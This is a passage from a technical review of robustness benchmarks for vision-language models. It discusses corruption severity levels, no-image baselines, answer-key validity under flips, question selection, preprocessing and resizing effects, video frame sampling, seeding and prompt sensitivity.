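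The glass blur levels may be labelled in the wrong order, which would make the models' results unsurprising. Programs for glass blur typically smooth the image, swap neighbouring pixels and smooth it again. The paper's parameter list gives only the smoothing strength, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the amount of swapping stays constant, stronger smoothing could hide the jagged traces that swapping leaves, and the "high" images might be easier to read than the "low" ones.

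Saxena and colleagues use two measures to find out how common such reversals are. They follow each of the nine models through the three levels of each of the 42 graded corruptions, which gives 378 sequences per question set. A sequence counts as a *monotonicity violation* if

$$\Delta_{\text{low}}>\Delta_{\text{mid}}\quad\text{or}\quad\Delta_{\text{mid}}>\Delta_{\text{high}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the accuracy drop. The second measure is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between level and drop. It equals 1 if the drop grows at every step and −1 if it shrinks at every step. With three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

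| Question set | Sequences with a violation | Mean $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

These rates overstate the problem, because a difference of one question counts as a violation, and chance alone would produce many of these. On average, damage does increase with the severity label. On MMBench, the number of drops larger than 10 points rises from 2 at low severity to 9 at mid and 38 at high, out of 378 at each level. The labels are much less reliable for comparing one corruption with another.

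### When corruption raises accuracy

Some models score higher on degraded images. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this the visual-quality paradox in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In their main comparison, they applied five corruptions to several question sets and tested small open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA models. The table shows percent accuracy on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about figures, and TextVQA, which requires reading text in images.

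| Model and question set | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, MathVista | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, MathVista | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MathVista | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, TextVQA | 58.2 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 57.1 |
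| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 77.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 73.7 |

LLaVA-v1.5 gains an average of 1.08 points on MathVista. LLaVA-v1.6 gains 0.35 points on the image questions in ScienceQA, a school science benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL gains on neither benchmark, and every model loses accuracy on TextVQA, where the answers depend on fine detail.

Xing and colleagues propose that degradation makes a model concentrate on the relevant parts of the image. On ScienceQA, LLaVA-v1.5's attention to the image became more concentrated as severity rose. But this measurement covers only one model, and attention can also be concentrated on irrelevant parts of the image.

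The five gains in the first row are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all five are measured against the same clean score. If that score, 23.3%, was low by chance, every corruption would appear to help. The same caution applies to VLM-RobustBench, where Qwen3-VL-4B beat its clean score on MMMU-Pro in 74% of the 133 settings. Low accuracy also makes gains more likely, because random changes of answer move a score towards the rate expected from guessing. On questions with four options, that rate is 25%, so a model at 23% would gain slightly from such changes and a model at 62% would lose.

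Xing and colleagues do not state which severity level they used for the main results, so readers cannot place the gains on a severity curve. In their additional tests of two Phi models, all 20 of each model's scores under fog, including those for subtopics, are identical to its scores on clean images. The most likely explanation is that these models received the clean images in the fog test too.

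Accuracy measures only the net change in correct answers, so a model can gain accuracy under corruption and still get many questions wrong that it previously answered correctly. Across the 13 models in Bench-C, Sui and colleagues found that 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong under corruption and 4.8% from wrong to right. They also followed each question through all five levels of each corruption, for 209,703 sequences in total, to separate corrections that last to level 5 from those that do not.

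As severity rose, the option probabilities improved on questions that a model had first answered wrongly, but worsened by more on those it had first answered correctly. Sui and colleagues interpret this as a sign that strong corruption makes a model's answers unstable, so some happen to become correct.

This is a plausible explanation for the LLaVA gains, but Sui and colleagues did not test it on MathVista. They also selected their questions because three small models changed their answers under corruption, so such changes are probably more common in Bench-C than on ordinary questions. Repeating the MathVista runs with a new random seed and at neighbouring severity levels would test the explanation directly. If the degraded images help, LLaVA should correct its answers to mostly the same questions each time.

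### Duration as severity

For video, strength also depends on how long an alteration lasts. Agarwal and colleagues chose one second for MVTamperBench because, in preliminary experiments, some models' frame sampling could miss shorter alterations, while those longer than three seconds often resembled normal scene changes.

They also tested eight of their 45 models at three durations. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "tampered" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of tampered videos that the model detects).

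| Model | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.006 | 0.158 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.009 | 0.201 | 0.257 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.044 | 0.257 | 0.249 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.352 | 0.485 | 0.499 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.707 | 0.763 | 0.769 |
| Aria | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.782 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.721 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.898 | 0.901 |

Longer alterations are easier to detect, so the one-second version is the hardest of the three. It also exaggerates differences between models the most. The gap between the two Qwen2-VL models shrinks from 0.34 at one second to 0.24 at three, and Qwen2-VL-7B overtakes LLaVA-OneVision-72B.

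A score near zero with one second of tampering may mean that a model cannot recognize tampering, or that it received few or no altered frames. A model that takes eight evenly spaced frames from a 20-second clip gets one every 2.5 seconds, and may receive none from the altered second. The jump in scores with two seconds of tampering fits the sampling explanation, at least for the weakest models. The other 37 models have only a one-second score, which isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

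### Reporting curves before averages

A campaign should publish each model's accuracy at every severity level, starting with the clean images, before averaging, because an average can hide how accuracy changes with severity. In VLM-RobustBench, glass blur and zoom blur lower the Qwen3-VL models' accuracy by nearly the same amount on average over the three levels, 5.6 and 5.4 points. But as the level rises, the loss from glass blur falls, unexpectedly, from 7.0 to 4.1 points, while the loss from zoom blur grows from 0.6 to 10.9.

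Plots of accuracy against corruption strength should show the actual parameter, such as the blur radius, on the horizontal axis as well as the severity level. Human accuracy on a sample of the same degraded images would add a reference line and show where the questions become unanswerable.

Curves also allow comparisons that do not depend on how the severity levels are labeled. With linear interpolation between the published points for zoom blur, InternVL3.5 loses 5 points at a zoom factor of about 0.044 and Qwen3-VL at about 0.062, so Qwen3-VL tolerates roughly 40% more zoom blur for the same loss.

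If a ranking needs a single number, the campaign can average each curve over a stated range of strengths, then shift the range and rank the models again. If the order changes, as it did for the two Qwen3-VL models under upsampling and elastic distortion, the campaign should report both orders.

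## Choosing questions and task categories

How much a corruption hurts a model's accuracy depends on the question as well as the setting. Designers therefore sort questions into task categories, such as reading text, counting, judging positions and reasoning, and give every model the same questions in each. The category scores show which abilities a model loses and whether one large category determines the overall result.

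### Capabilities in MLLM-IC

Qiu and colleagues arranged the questions of MLLM-IC in a three-level hierarchy with 34 narrow capabilities at the bottom. The middle level has five groups:

- global context sensing: the overall atmosphere or layout of a scene
- instance and part recognition: individual objects and their parts
- spatial perception: position, orientation and arrangement
- knowledge reasoning: conclusions that need outside knowledge
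- logical reasoning: deductions, predictions and comparisons from the material given

The reduced set has 50 questions per capability, or 1,700 in total. The table gives percent accuracy on corrupted images for five of the 11 models that Qiu and colleagues tested on it. The last row is calculated from the five groups.

| Capability group | LLaVA-1.5 | TransCore-M | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mean of all 11 |
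|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial perception | 55.9 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 53.0 |
| Knowledge reasoning | 48.7 | 51.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 53.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 66.1 | 69.5 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 73.7 | 61.6 |
| Instance recognition | 67.6 | 74.0 | 57.8 | 73.8 | 73.4 | 61.8 |
| Global context | 72.5 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 80.8 | 69.4 |
| Published overall score | 62.7 | 66.3 | 62.2 | 71.9 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
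| Equal weight per group | 62.2 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 59.9 |

GPT-4o ranks third of the 11 models on knowledge reasoning but ninth on instance recognition, a difference that can't be seen in its overall score. Weighting also changes which model scores higher overall. LLaVA-1.5 leads GPT-4o by half a point in the published overall score, but GPT-4o leads by 1.4 points if the five groups count equally.

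GPT-4o's accuracy also fell the most under corruption, by 8.3 points. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but it had little room to fall because its clean accuracy was only 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The table doesn't show which ability corruption reduces most, because it doesn't give each group's accuracy on uncorrupted images. Spatial questions may have the lowest scores simply because they are hard. For one model, DeepSeek-VL, Qiu and colleagues measured the change from the mildest severity level to the strongest. Over that range, blur lowered accuracy by 25% on instance recognition and by 17% on spatial perception, while geometric changes hardly affected performance on whole-scene understanding.

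*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim et al., 2025) compared two tasks under the same 19 corruptions, each at five levels. TextVQA-C requires reading text in photographs, and GQA-C requires reasoning about objects and their relations. Performance on text reading fell most under defocus blur and snow. Performance on object reasoning fell most under frost and impulse noise, and least under motion blur and brightness changes. The most harmful corruptions for one task are therefore a poor guide to those for the other.

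Usama and colleagues connect this pattern to how transformers, the type of network in most VLMs, tend to favour coarse image structure over fine detail. However, they tested only LLaVA 1.5, so the pattern may be specific to that model. The two question sets also use different photographs, which the same corruption may affect differently. Asking a reading question, a counting question and a position question about each photograph would remove this confound.

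Dividing a benchmark into very narrow categories leaves few questions in each. In VLM-RobustBench, models lose more accuracy on art than on any other MMMU-Pro subject, 4.8 points on average. But 532 questions spread over 30 subjects leave about 18 per subject, so this loss is less than one question per model and setting.

### Questions that need the image

A question that a model can answer from the text alone is a poor test of visual robustness, because its answer can stay correct however badly the image deteriorates. Such questions also dilute the accuracy drop. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions from the text, and loses $d$ points on the others, its measured drop is

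$$\Delta=(1-p)\,d.$$

Suppose model A answers 60% of the questions from the text alone and loses 20 points on the rest, while model B answers 20% from the text alone and loses 12 points on the rest. Their measured drops across all questions are 8.0 and 9.6 points. Model A looks more robust, although it loses more on the questions where it needs the image.

The no-image baseline estimates how many questions models can answer without seeing the image. Saxena and colleagues found that their nine main models averaged 88.2% clean accuracy on MMBench and 36.0% on MMMU-Pro. Without images, the averages were about 41% and 24%. The average visual gain (clean accuracy minus the no-image baseline) was therefore 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro.

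They interpret the small gain on MMMU-Pro as a sign that models can rely on language there. That is probably part of the explanation, since guessing among its ten options would give only 10%. But visual gain is also small when a question needs the image and the model cannot use it. This must happen often on MMMU-Pro, where clean accuracy is 36%. Stronger models could have a much larger visual gain on the same questions.

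Three Qwen3-VL models show how this affects a comparison. On MMMU-Pro, their visual gains are 7.1, 11.4 and 17.0 points, from the smallest model to the largest, and their largest drops are 7.4, 9.0 and 14.5. The smallest model has the smallest drop, at least partly because it gained the least from the images, which is why some scores divide the drop by visual gain. Its drop exceeds its visual gain, so it did slightly worse with badly distorted images than with none. The difference is only about two questions, but a corrupted image can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information.

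Questions in standard sets often depend only weakly on their images. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. It attributes this to questions whose wording or options make only one answer plausible, and to questions that can be answered from general knowledge.

The baseline can also vary greatly between tasks in one benchmark. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from 13 tasks for three models. Scores barely changed on three tasks but fell by up to 60 points on others. In a multiple-choice version of a volume task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B answered every question correctly without images. A campaign should therefore report visual gain for each category as well as overall.

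Benchmarks can avoid such shortcuts. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compares different phrasings of the same questions and reports that six open models scored only 1% to 9% without images.

For its no-image run, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the image and leaves the prompt and scoring rules unchanged. It also includes the opposite control, giving the model the image and answer options without the question. A high score there would mean that the question hardly matters.

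Some models cannot run without an image. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave those models a plain grey image of the original size and gave the others only text. This is a sensible workaround, but a model may react differently to a blank image than to no image, so researchers who mix the two methods should report which one they used for each model.

*HumanVQA* also repeated its analysis on only the questions that each model missed without the image, between 317 and 498 of the 960. This removes most text-only successes but leaves each model with a different set of questions. A ranking is fairer if the same questions are removed for every model, such as those that most models can answer from the text. One text-only run is not enough to identify these questions, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *MMGist* sampled eight replies per question, which helps to distinguish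 consistently correct answers from lucky guesses.

### Whether the correct answer survives

The accuracy drop is meaningful only if the answer key still holds for the corrupted image, and some corruptions change the correct answers to some questions. For example, if a cup is to the left of a plate, mirroring the image puts it on the right. A model that correctly answers "right" is then marked wrong, while a model that ignores the image and answers "left" may be marked correct.

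The on-off changes in VLM-RobustBench carry the greatest risk of this. The table gives the average drop over nine models, in percentage points.

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro | Possible effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 | above and below change places; text is upside down and mirrored |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 | black becomes white, and other colours become their opposites |
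| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 | left and right change places; text is mirrored |
| Histogram equalization | 3.5 | 0.3 | light and dark tones shift |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 | evidence about colour disappears |
| Channel swap | 3.2 | 0.0 | some colours turn into others |
| Autocontrast | 0.0 | −0.2 | usually none |

On MMBench, vertical flipping does more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at high severity. Saxena and colleagues conclude that VLMs have strong priors about orientation. They also conclude from the colour-inversion results that perception, but not reasoning, depends on absolute colours.

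Part of these drops may instead come from image changes that also changed the correct answers. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answer key fixed, and they describe no check that the key still applied. The drop for horizontal flips equals about 60 of the 869 questions. If mirroring reversed the correct answer to 30 of the 869, a model that read every mirrored image perfectly could still lose about 3.5 percentage points, half the observed drop. The real number of reversed answers is unknown, so these results are weak evidence that a simple flip makes models fail.

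Graded corruptions can cause the same problem. At high severity, the benchmark shifts hues by 90 degrees and removes all colour saturation. Image style has the largest average drop of any MMBench category, 5.3 points, and a corruption can plausibly change a picture's style. MMCBench scores captions against the original image, but one of its corruptions reduces the picture to its edges, so a caption that accurately describes the resulting line drawing may score lower.

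A corruption can remove the evidence for an answer without changing the answer. A red car is still red when its photo turns grey, but nobody can tell that from the photo. Qiu and colleagues set the top severity of some corruptions at the point where people could still recognize the image. This limit is useful, but a sign in a recognizable street scene may no longer be legible.

Filtering by question category is the easiest way to handle corruptions that can make the answer key wrong. Designers can mark the risky combinations in advance: position questions with flips, colour questions with inversion, greyscale or hue shifts, and reading questions with anything that mirrors text. They can then drop these pairs or, where the new answer is certain, correct the answer key. Correcting the key is better for left-right questions, because dropping the pairs would remove the spatial questions from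 the test.

People should check the remaining image-question pairs, or at least a sample of them. Two or more people see the question and the corrupted image, but not the original, and choose an option or "cannot tell". If most choose the option in the key, the pair stays. If they agree on another option, the key is wrong for that image, and if they cannot tell, the pair measures guessing. Evaluators must then recalculate clean accuracy on the questions that remain in each setting, because otherwise the drop in accuracy would be calculated from two different sets of questions.

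### Selecting the questions that respond

Even valid questions that need the image may be too easy to reveal differences between models. Sui and colleagues built Bench-C by searching for questions whose answers change under corruption. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and had three small models (MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) answer each one under 19 corruptions at five levels.

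For each selector and corruption, they measured how much the answer varied over the five levels. If a question has $K$ options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$, the variation is

$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right).$$

Five identical answers give $G=0$. If a selector chooses C three times and D twice on a question with four options, then $G=\tfrac43(1-0.36-0.16)=0.64$. The question's responsiveness score $\kappa$ is the average of $G$ over all corruptions and selectors.

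Sui and colleagues first removed every question on which at least one selector never varied its answer within a corruption, which left 1,750. They then added a novelty score to $\kappa$ to limit near-duplicates. The novelty score is higher when a question's text and image differ from those already chosen. The 849 questions with an above-average total became Bench-C.

The formula does not use the clean answer. If a model is right on the clean image and then gives the same wrong answer at all five levels, its $G$ is 0, even though it clearly fails under corruption. A small model that guesses at random throughout gets a high $G$. So $\kappa$ measures how unstable the answers are, which only partly overlaps with sensitivity to corruption.

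To test how much the set depends on the selectors, Sui and colleagues left each one out in turn. The table shows how many of the 849 questions remained when they kept the pool of 1,750 fixed and when they recomputed it.

| Selector left out | Retained, fixed pool | Retained, recomputed pool |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 726 | 690 |
| MoonDream2 | 705 | 641 |
| Ovis2-1B | 727 | 674 |

Two random sets of 849 questions from the same 1,750 would share about 412, so the selection is far from arbitrary. But about a quarter of the questions drop out when MoonDream2 is removed. The test leaves two of the three original selectors in place each time, so it gives little evidence of what three different models would have chosen.

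The selection also changed the task mix. Questions about web pages, maps, charts and image retrieval became more common, while questions about coarse perception and driving became rarer. The selection is a sensible way to find failures, but Sui and colleagues state that Bench-C does not estimate how often models fail in general. A model's average loss on Bench-C therefore does not predict its loss on the six original benchmarks.

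It is less certain whether the selected questions separate models better. The answers of the 13 tested models also varied a great deal on these questions, which confirms that corruption affects the answers of models other than those used to select them. But if corruption affects every model's answers to a question equally, that question doesn't reveal any difference between the models. A direct test would compare the spread of accuracy drops across models on Bench-C with the spread on 849 random questions from the original pool.

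MMCBench allows this kind of comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose 1,000 "hard" images from 3 million by selecting those whose captions from three small models changed most under corruption. They also drew a random subset. The table gives caption-similarity scores under heavy corruption, out of a maximum of 2,900.

| Model | Selector | Hard | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | no | 815 | 841 | 26 |
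| LLaVA-v1.5 (7B) | no | 728 | 781 | 53 |
| OpenFlamingo (MPT 1B) | no | 607 | 633 | 26 |
| BLIP Large | no | 558 | 692 | 134 |
| BLIP Base | yes | 468 | 645 | 177 |
| GIT Base | yes | 468 | 630 | 162 |
| ViT-GPT2 | yes | 357 | 503 | 146 |

Zhang and colleagues take the lower scores on the hard images as evidence that the selection works. For the three selectors, the lower scores are partly a result of the selection itself, because the images were chosen based on changes in these models' captions. The selectors have three of the four largest differences in the ranking. BLIP Base narrowly beats OpenFlamingo on random images but trails it by 139 points on hard ones. BLIP Large, which is closely related to a selector, also falls behind OpenFlamingo.

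The hard subset separates the other models somewhat better. Without the selector models, the gap between the best and worst scores under heavy corruption is 440 points on hard images and 373 on random ones. This gain is modest, and selecting hard images also reverses some rankings. Benchmark designers who want the gain should exclude the selectors and closely related models from the ranking, select images within each task category to keep the mix the same, and also publish results on a random subset.

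### Answering despite a corruption and detecting one

Most of the campaigns test whether a model can still do its task when the input is damaged, whereas MVTamperBench (Agarwal et al.) tests whether a model can detect the damage. Both abilities are useful, since a dashboard assistant should read a road sign through rain and a system that screens surveillance footage should flag a missing second of video.

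The names of MVTamperBench's 19 task categories are easy to misread. Names such as "episodic reasoning" and "counterfactual inference" describe the tasks for which other researchers collected the source videos, but models in MVTamperBench only had to detect tampering, not perform those tasks. Agarwal and colleagues report that tampering was easier to detect in episodic-reasoning videos than in counterfactual-inference ones, and attribute this to the reasoning each task requires. Differences in the footage are a simpler explanation. The episodic-reasoning videos come from TV shows, while other categories use simulated scenes or recordings of indoor navigation, and a one-second alteration may be more visible in some kinds of footage than in others.

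Detection also needs its own baseline, as answering needs the no-image run. Agarwal and colleagues paired tampered videos with untampered ones to balance the two classes. With equal numbers of each, a model that answers "yes" every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}=0.67.$$

Aria and InternVL2.5-8B each scored 0.72 and Phi-3.5-Vision scored 0.71, only slightly better than this trivial strategy. A score near zero means that a model almost never identified tampered videos as tampered, which could result from either poor vision or a habit of answering "no". The share of untampered videos that each model wrongly flags would help distinguish these cases.

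The same videos could measure both abilities, because the source collection, MVBench, already has a question about the content of each video. Designers could ask models that question before and after tampering, then ask whether the video had been altered. The 19 categories would then describe what the models do. Designers would still have to check the answer key, because dropping or masking one second can remove the event that a question is about.

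## Giving every model the same image and the same prompt

Each model's own software prepares the image before it reaches the network, so two models given the same corrupted file can process very different images. The same prompt can also work well for one model and poorly for another. Either difference can make a model seem more or less robust than it is.

### From the file to the visual tokens

A model's preprocessing software decodes the image file, resizes the image, sometimes crops it or cuts it into tiles, and passes the result to the vision encoder, which produces the visual tokens. Models differ most in how they treat large images. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to a fixed width of 336 pixels. InternVL2.5 cuts a large image into tiles and adds a smaller copy of the whole image. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* counts 256 visual tokens for each tile and for the copy. Qwen3-VL uses more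 tokens for larger images. According to *Mind the Spike* (2026), a square image 384 pixels wide becomes 144 tokens and one 768 pixels wide becomes 576.

Suppose a campaign applies a blur five pixels wide to a photograph 2,000 pixels wide. The width of the blur at the model's input is

$$w_{\text{input}}=w_{\text{file}}\times\frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{file}}},$$

where $L$ is the width of the image. A model that shrinks the photograph to 400 pixels gets a blur one pixel wide, which is barely visible. A model that reads the photograph as 25 full-resolution tiles, each 400 pixels wide, gets all five pixels of blur. The first model will probably lose less accuracy, but shrinking has already removed the finest detail from its clean image too. Its drop may be small because it never had that detail to lose.

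Noise shrinks in the same way. If each pixel of the small image is the average of 25 original pixels, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 falls to 0.02, which is the difference between the high and low levels of Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench. The same fivefold reduction takes Gaussian blur from its high level, a radius of 2.5 pixels, to its low level of 0.5. But resizing doesn't change the angle of a 30-degree rotation or how dark a darkened image is. Resizing therefore changes how strong the corruptions are relative to each other, and it does so differently for each model.

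Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) measured this effect in *Believing Is Seeing*, using images that contradict a model's expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They estimated a weight for how strongly image clarity affects whether the model answers from the image, with zero meaning no effect. For three models with fixed inputs of 336 or 224 pixels, the weights were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01 when the researchers degraded the full-size image, and 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when they resized the image before degrading it. They recommend stating corruption levels in pixels at the model's input.

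Blur and noise on the full-size image also had little effect on Llama-3.2, which uses tiles. Tiling preserves a fine blur only if the tiles come from the full-resolution image, but many tiling models first shrink any image that would need too many tiles. Benchmark designers should therefore check the size of the image each model processes instead of inferring it from the model's design.

### Corrupting before or after resizing

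Corrupting the original file and letting each model's software preprocess it measures the complete system. This suits someone choosing a model for a camera that produces 2,000-pixel images, because the software will also shrink the images in use. It does not show how well the network itself handles blur.

Resizing every image to a common size before corrupting it comes closer to answering that second question. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* sets the longer edge of each image to one of six sizes from 224 to 2,048 pixels, and *Mind the Spike* resizes images to one square size before each model's preprocessing. However, a common image size guarantees equal damage only if no model resizes the image again. LLaVA-1.5, for example, shrinks a 768-pixel image to 336 pixels. The strictest method is to corrupt the image at each model's own input size, as Vankadaru and DuTell did, but then the models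 no longer receive the same picture.

The common image size can also determine which model scores highest. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from R-Bench, reduced the images for 1,200 questions to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer edge, and tested eight models. The table gives percent accuracy for the six open models.

| Model | Treatment of large images | 112 px | 336 px | 672 px | 1,344 px |
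|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | original resolution | 36.2 | 50.4 | 57.5 | 59.9 |
| Kimi-VL | original resolution | 36.9 | 46.9 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | tiles | 42.0 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | tiles | 40.3 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | tiles | 36.3 | 47.2 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | fixed size | 33.3 | 37.9 | 39.1 | 40.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision leads Qwen2.5-VL by 5.8 points at 112 pixels, ties with it at 336 and trails by 6.1 at 1,344. Li and colleagues conclude that tiling makes models more robust to low resolution but limits their best accuracy. MiniCPM-o does not fit this pattern, because it uses tiles yet loses 22 points between the largest and smallest sizes, more than Kimi-VL does.

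A small common image size is especially unfair when the task is reading text. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores in each task category and found that accuracy rose by about 3.7 points per 100 pixels of image size for reading text, but by less than 0.2 points for broad questions about a scene.

Padding an image with blank pixels can change a model's accuracy, even though it adds no information. When Li and colleagues added empty borders to 448-pixel images, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.3% at a padded size of 896 pixels and fell to 52.5% at 1,344. These differences are small, but they make it harder to interpret the effect of any corruption that changes an image's dimensions, such as upsampling or an added border. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) notes that a small resize can alter a model's token grid or tile layout as well as the pixels. Restoring the original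 dimensions after each corruption removes this complication, provided that the program rescales the image and does not crop it.

### Frames that the model never receives

Most video models process a sample of frames, so preprocessing can remove an alteration completely. In a 20-second MVTamperBench clip, the altered second runs from 9.5 to 10.5 seconds. If a model divides the clip into eight equal parts and takes the middle frame of each, the nearest sampled frames are at 8.75 and 11.25 seconds, and the model receives no altered frame. With nine parts, one frame falls at exactly 10 seconds. Sampling one more frame can therefore give the same model a chance to succeed on a clip it was certain to fail.

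Dropping a second of footage is even harder to detect, because no frame shows what is missing and a model that already skips 2.5 seconds between frames is unlikely to detect one slightly longer gap.

Agarwal and colleagues also moved the alteration to 25% and 75% of the way through the video. Each of the eight models they tested scored the same at all three positions, to three decimal places. They conclude that most models are insensitive to position. But moving the alteration should change which frames are affected, and therefore at least a few answers, so such exact agreement is surprising. The test needs repeating before anyone relies on its result.

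Frame sampling matters for ordinary video questions too. *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) tested models with 1, 10 and 50 frames. With very few frames, accuracy was sometimes close to guessing, and frames spread over the whole video gave much better results than consecutive frames from one part. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues, 2025) compared small VLMs under several sampling methods, giving every model the same frames each time. It confirmed that comparisons are biased when models use different methods, and recommended a standard method for each dataset.

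Evaluators can extract the frames once and give every model the same set. This may handicap a model built to process hundreds of frames, so a second run with each model's usual sampling is worthwhile. In both runs, evaluators should record the timestamp of every frame and report the number of clips from which each model received at least one altered frame. Scores on those clips alone show whether a model fails to recognize an alteration it received.

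### Making the images reproducible

To give every model the same random noise, snow or occlusion, Saxena and colleagues calculate a seed for image $i$ as

$$s_i=(1234\times1000003+i)\bmod 2^{32}.$$

Each image gets its own random pattern. The low, mid and high versions of an image start from the same random numbers because the seed does not depend on the severity level. This makes the levels easier to compare.

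A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, but a different seed might hide a different digit or face and produce a different result. Saxena and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that, because the seeds are fixed, cases where accuracy rises with severity reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance. Running a sample of the settings with several seeds would show how much the choice of seed matters.

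Another weakness of seeds based on an image's position in a list is that removing one question shifts all the later seeds. A seed calculated from the filename avoids this. Parikh and colleagues use a related method, a seeded hash, to choose which corruption each image receives.

The same seed can still produce different pixels after an update to an image-processing library. Storing the finished images avoids the problem but takes space. VLM-RobustBench has 133 altered versions for each of 1,401 questions, or at least 186,333 images. At one megabyte each, they would fill about 186 gigabytes. Publishing the code, the library versions and a checksum for each image takes less space and lets anyone who regenerates the images confirm that they match the originals.

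Stored images should be in a lossless format such as PNG. Saving them as JPEG adds a second corruption and smooths away some of the noise the first one added. This damage is easy to avoid, though it may be slight, since even strong JPEG compression lowered the MMBench scores of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 by less than a point. The clean images should go through the same saving steps as the corrupted ones. Published parameters also need units and an image size.

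### How the prompt changes the result

MVTamperBench shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Agarwal and colleagues tried three prompts on eight models. The structured prompt, which they used for the benchmark, asks about tampering and lists signs such as blackouts and rotated or repeated frames. The generic prompt asks only about "tampering, manipulation, or inconsistency". The third tells the model to check the video step by step before deciding. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

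| Model | Structured | Generic | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Aria | 0.721 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.721 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.707 | 0.201 | 0.208 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.352 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Aria and InternVL2.5-8B tie with the structured prompt, but with the generic one InternVL scores more than twice as high as Aria, which also falls behind Phi-3.5-Vision. The videos are the same in every column, so we can't tell from these changes which model handles damaged footage better. The changes may reflect whether a model can identify what counts as tampering when the prompt doesn't list the signs.

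Agarwal and colleagues report that the generic prompt produced many false alarms. The models must also have missed most of the tampered videos, because a model that always answered "yes" would raise every possible false alarm and still score higher, at 0.67.

The ranking of models may depend on the prompt's wording, even if the prompt is the same for clean and corrupted images. To check this, benchmark designers can choose three or four reasonable prompts in advance, run them on a subset of the questions and report the ranking for each. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results on corrupted images would favour whichever model gained most from that choice.

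### Misread answers and refusals

A model can also lose points because the scoring program misreads its reply. Suppose the model answers the bus question with "A blurred 17, so C". A program that extracts the first standalone capital letter records A and marks a correct answer wrong. Replies like this may become more common on damaged images because models tend to comment on the damage, and the resulting drop in score would reflect a change in phrasing.

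Saxena and colleagues reduce the risk of unreadable replies by asking for only the letter of the correct option. When they ask for reasoning, they require a last line in a fixed format. Evaluators should still report the share of replies they could not parse in each condition. If that share rises from 1% to 6% under blur, up to five points of the accuracy drop may come from parsing failures rather than errors in vision.

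A clean score far below chance is another warning sign, and researchers should read the raw replies before drawing any conclusion about robustness from it.

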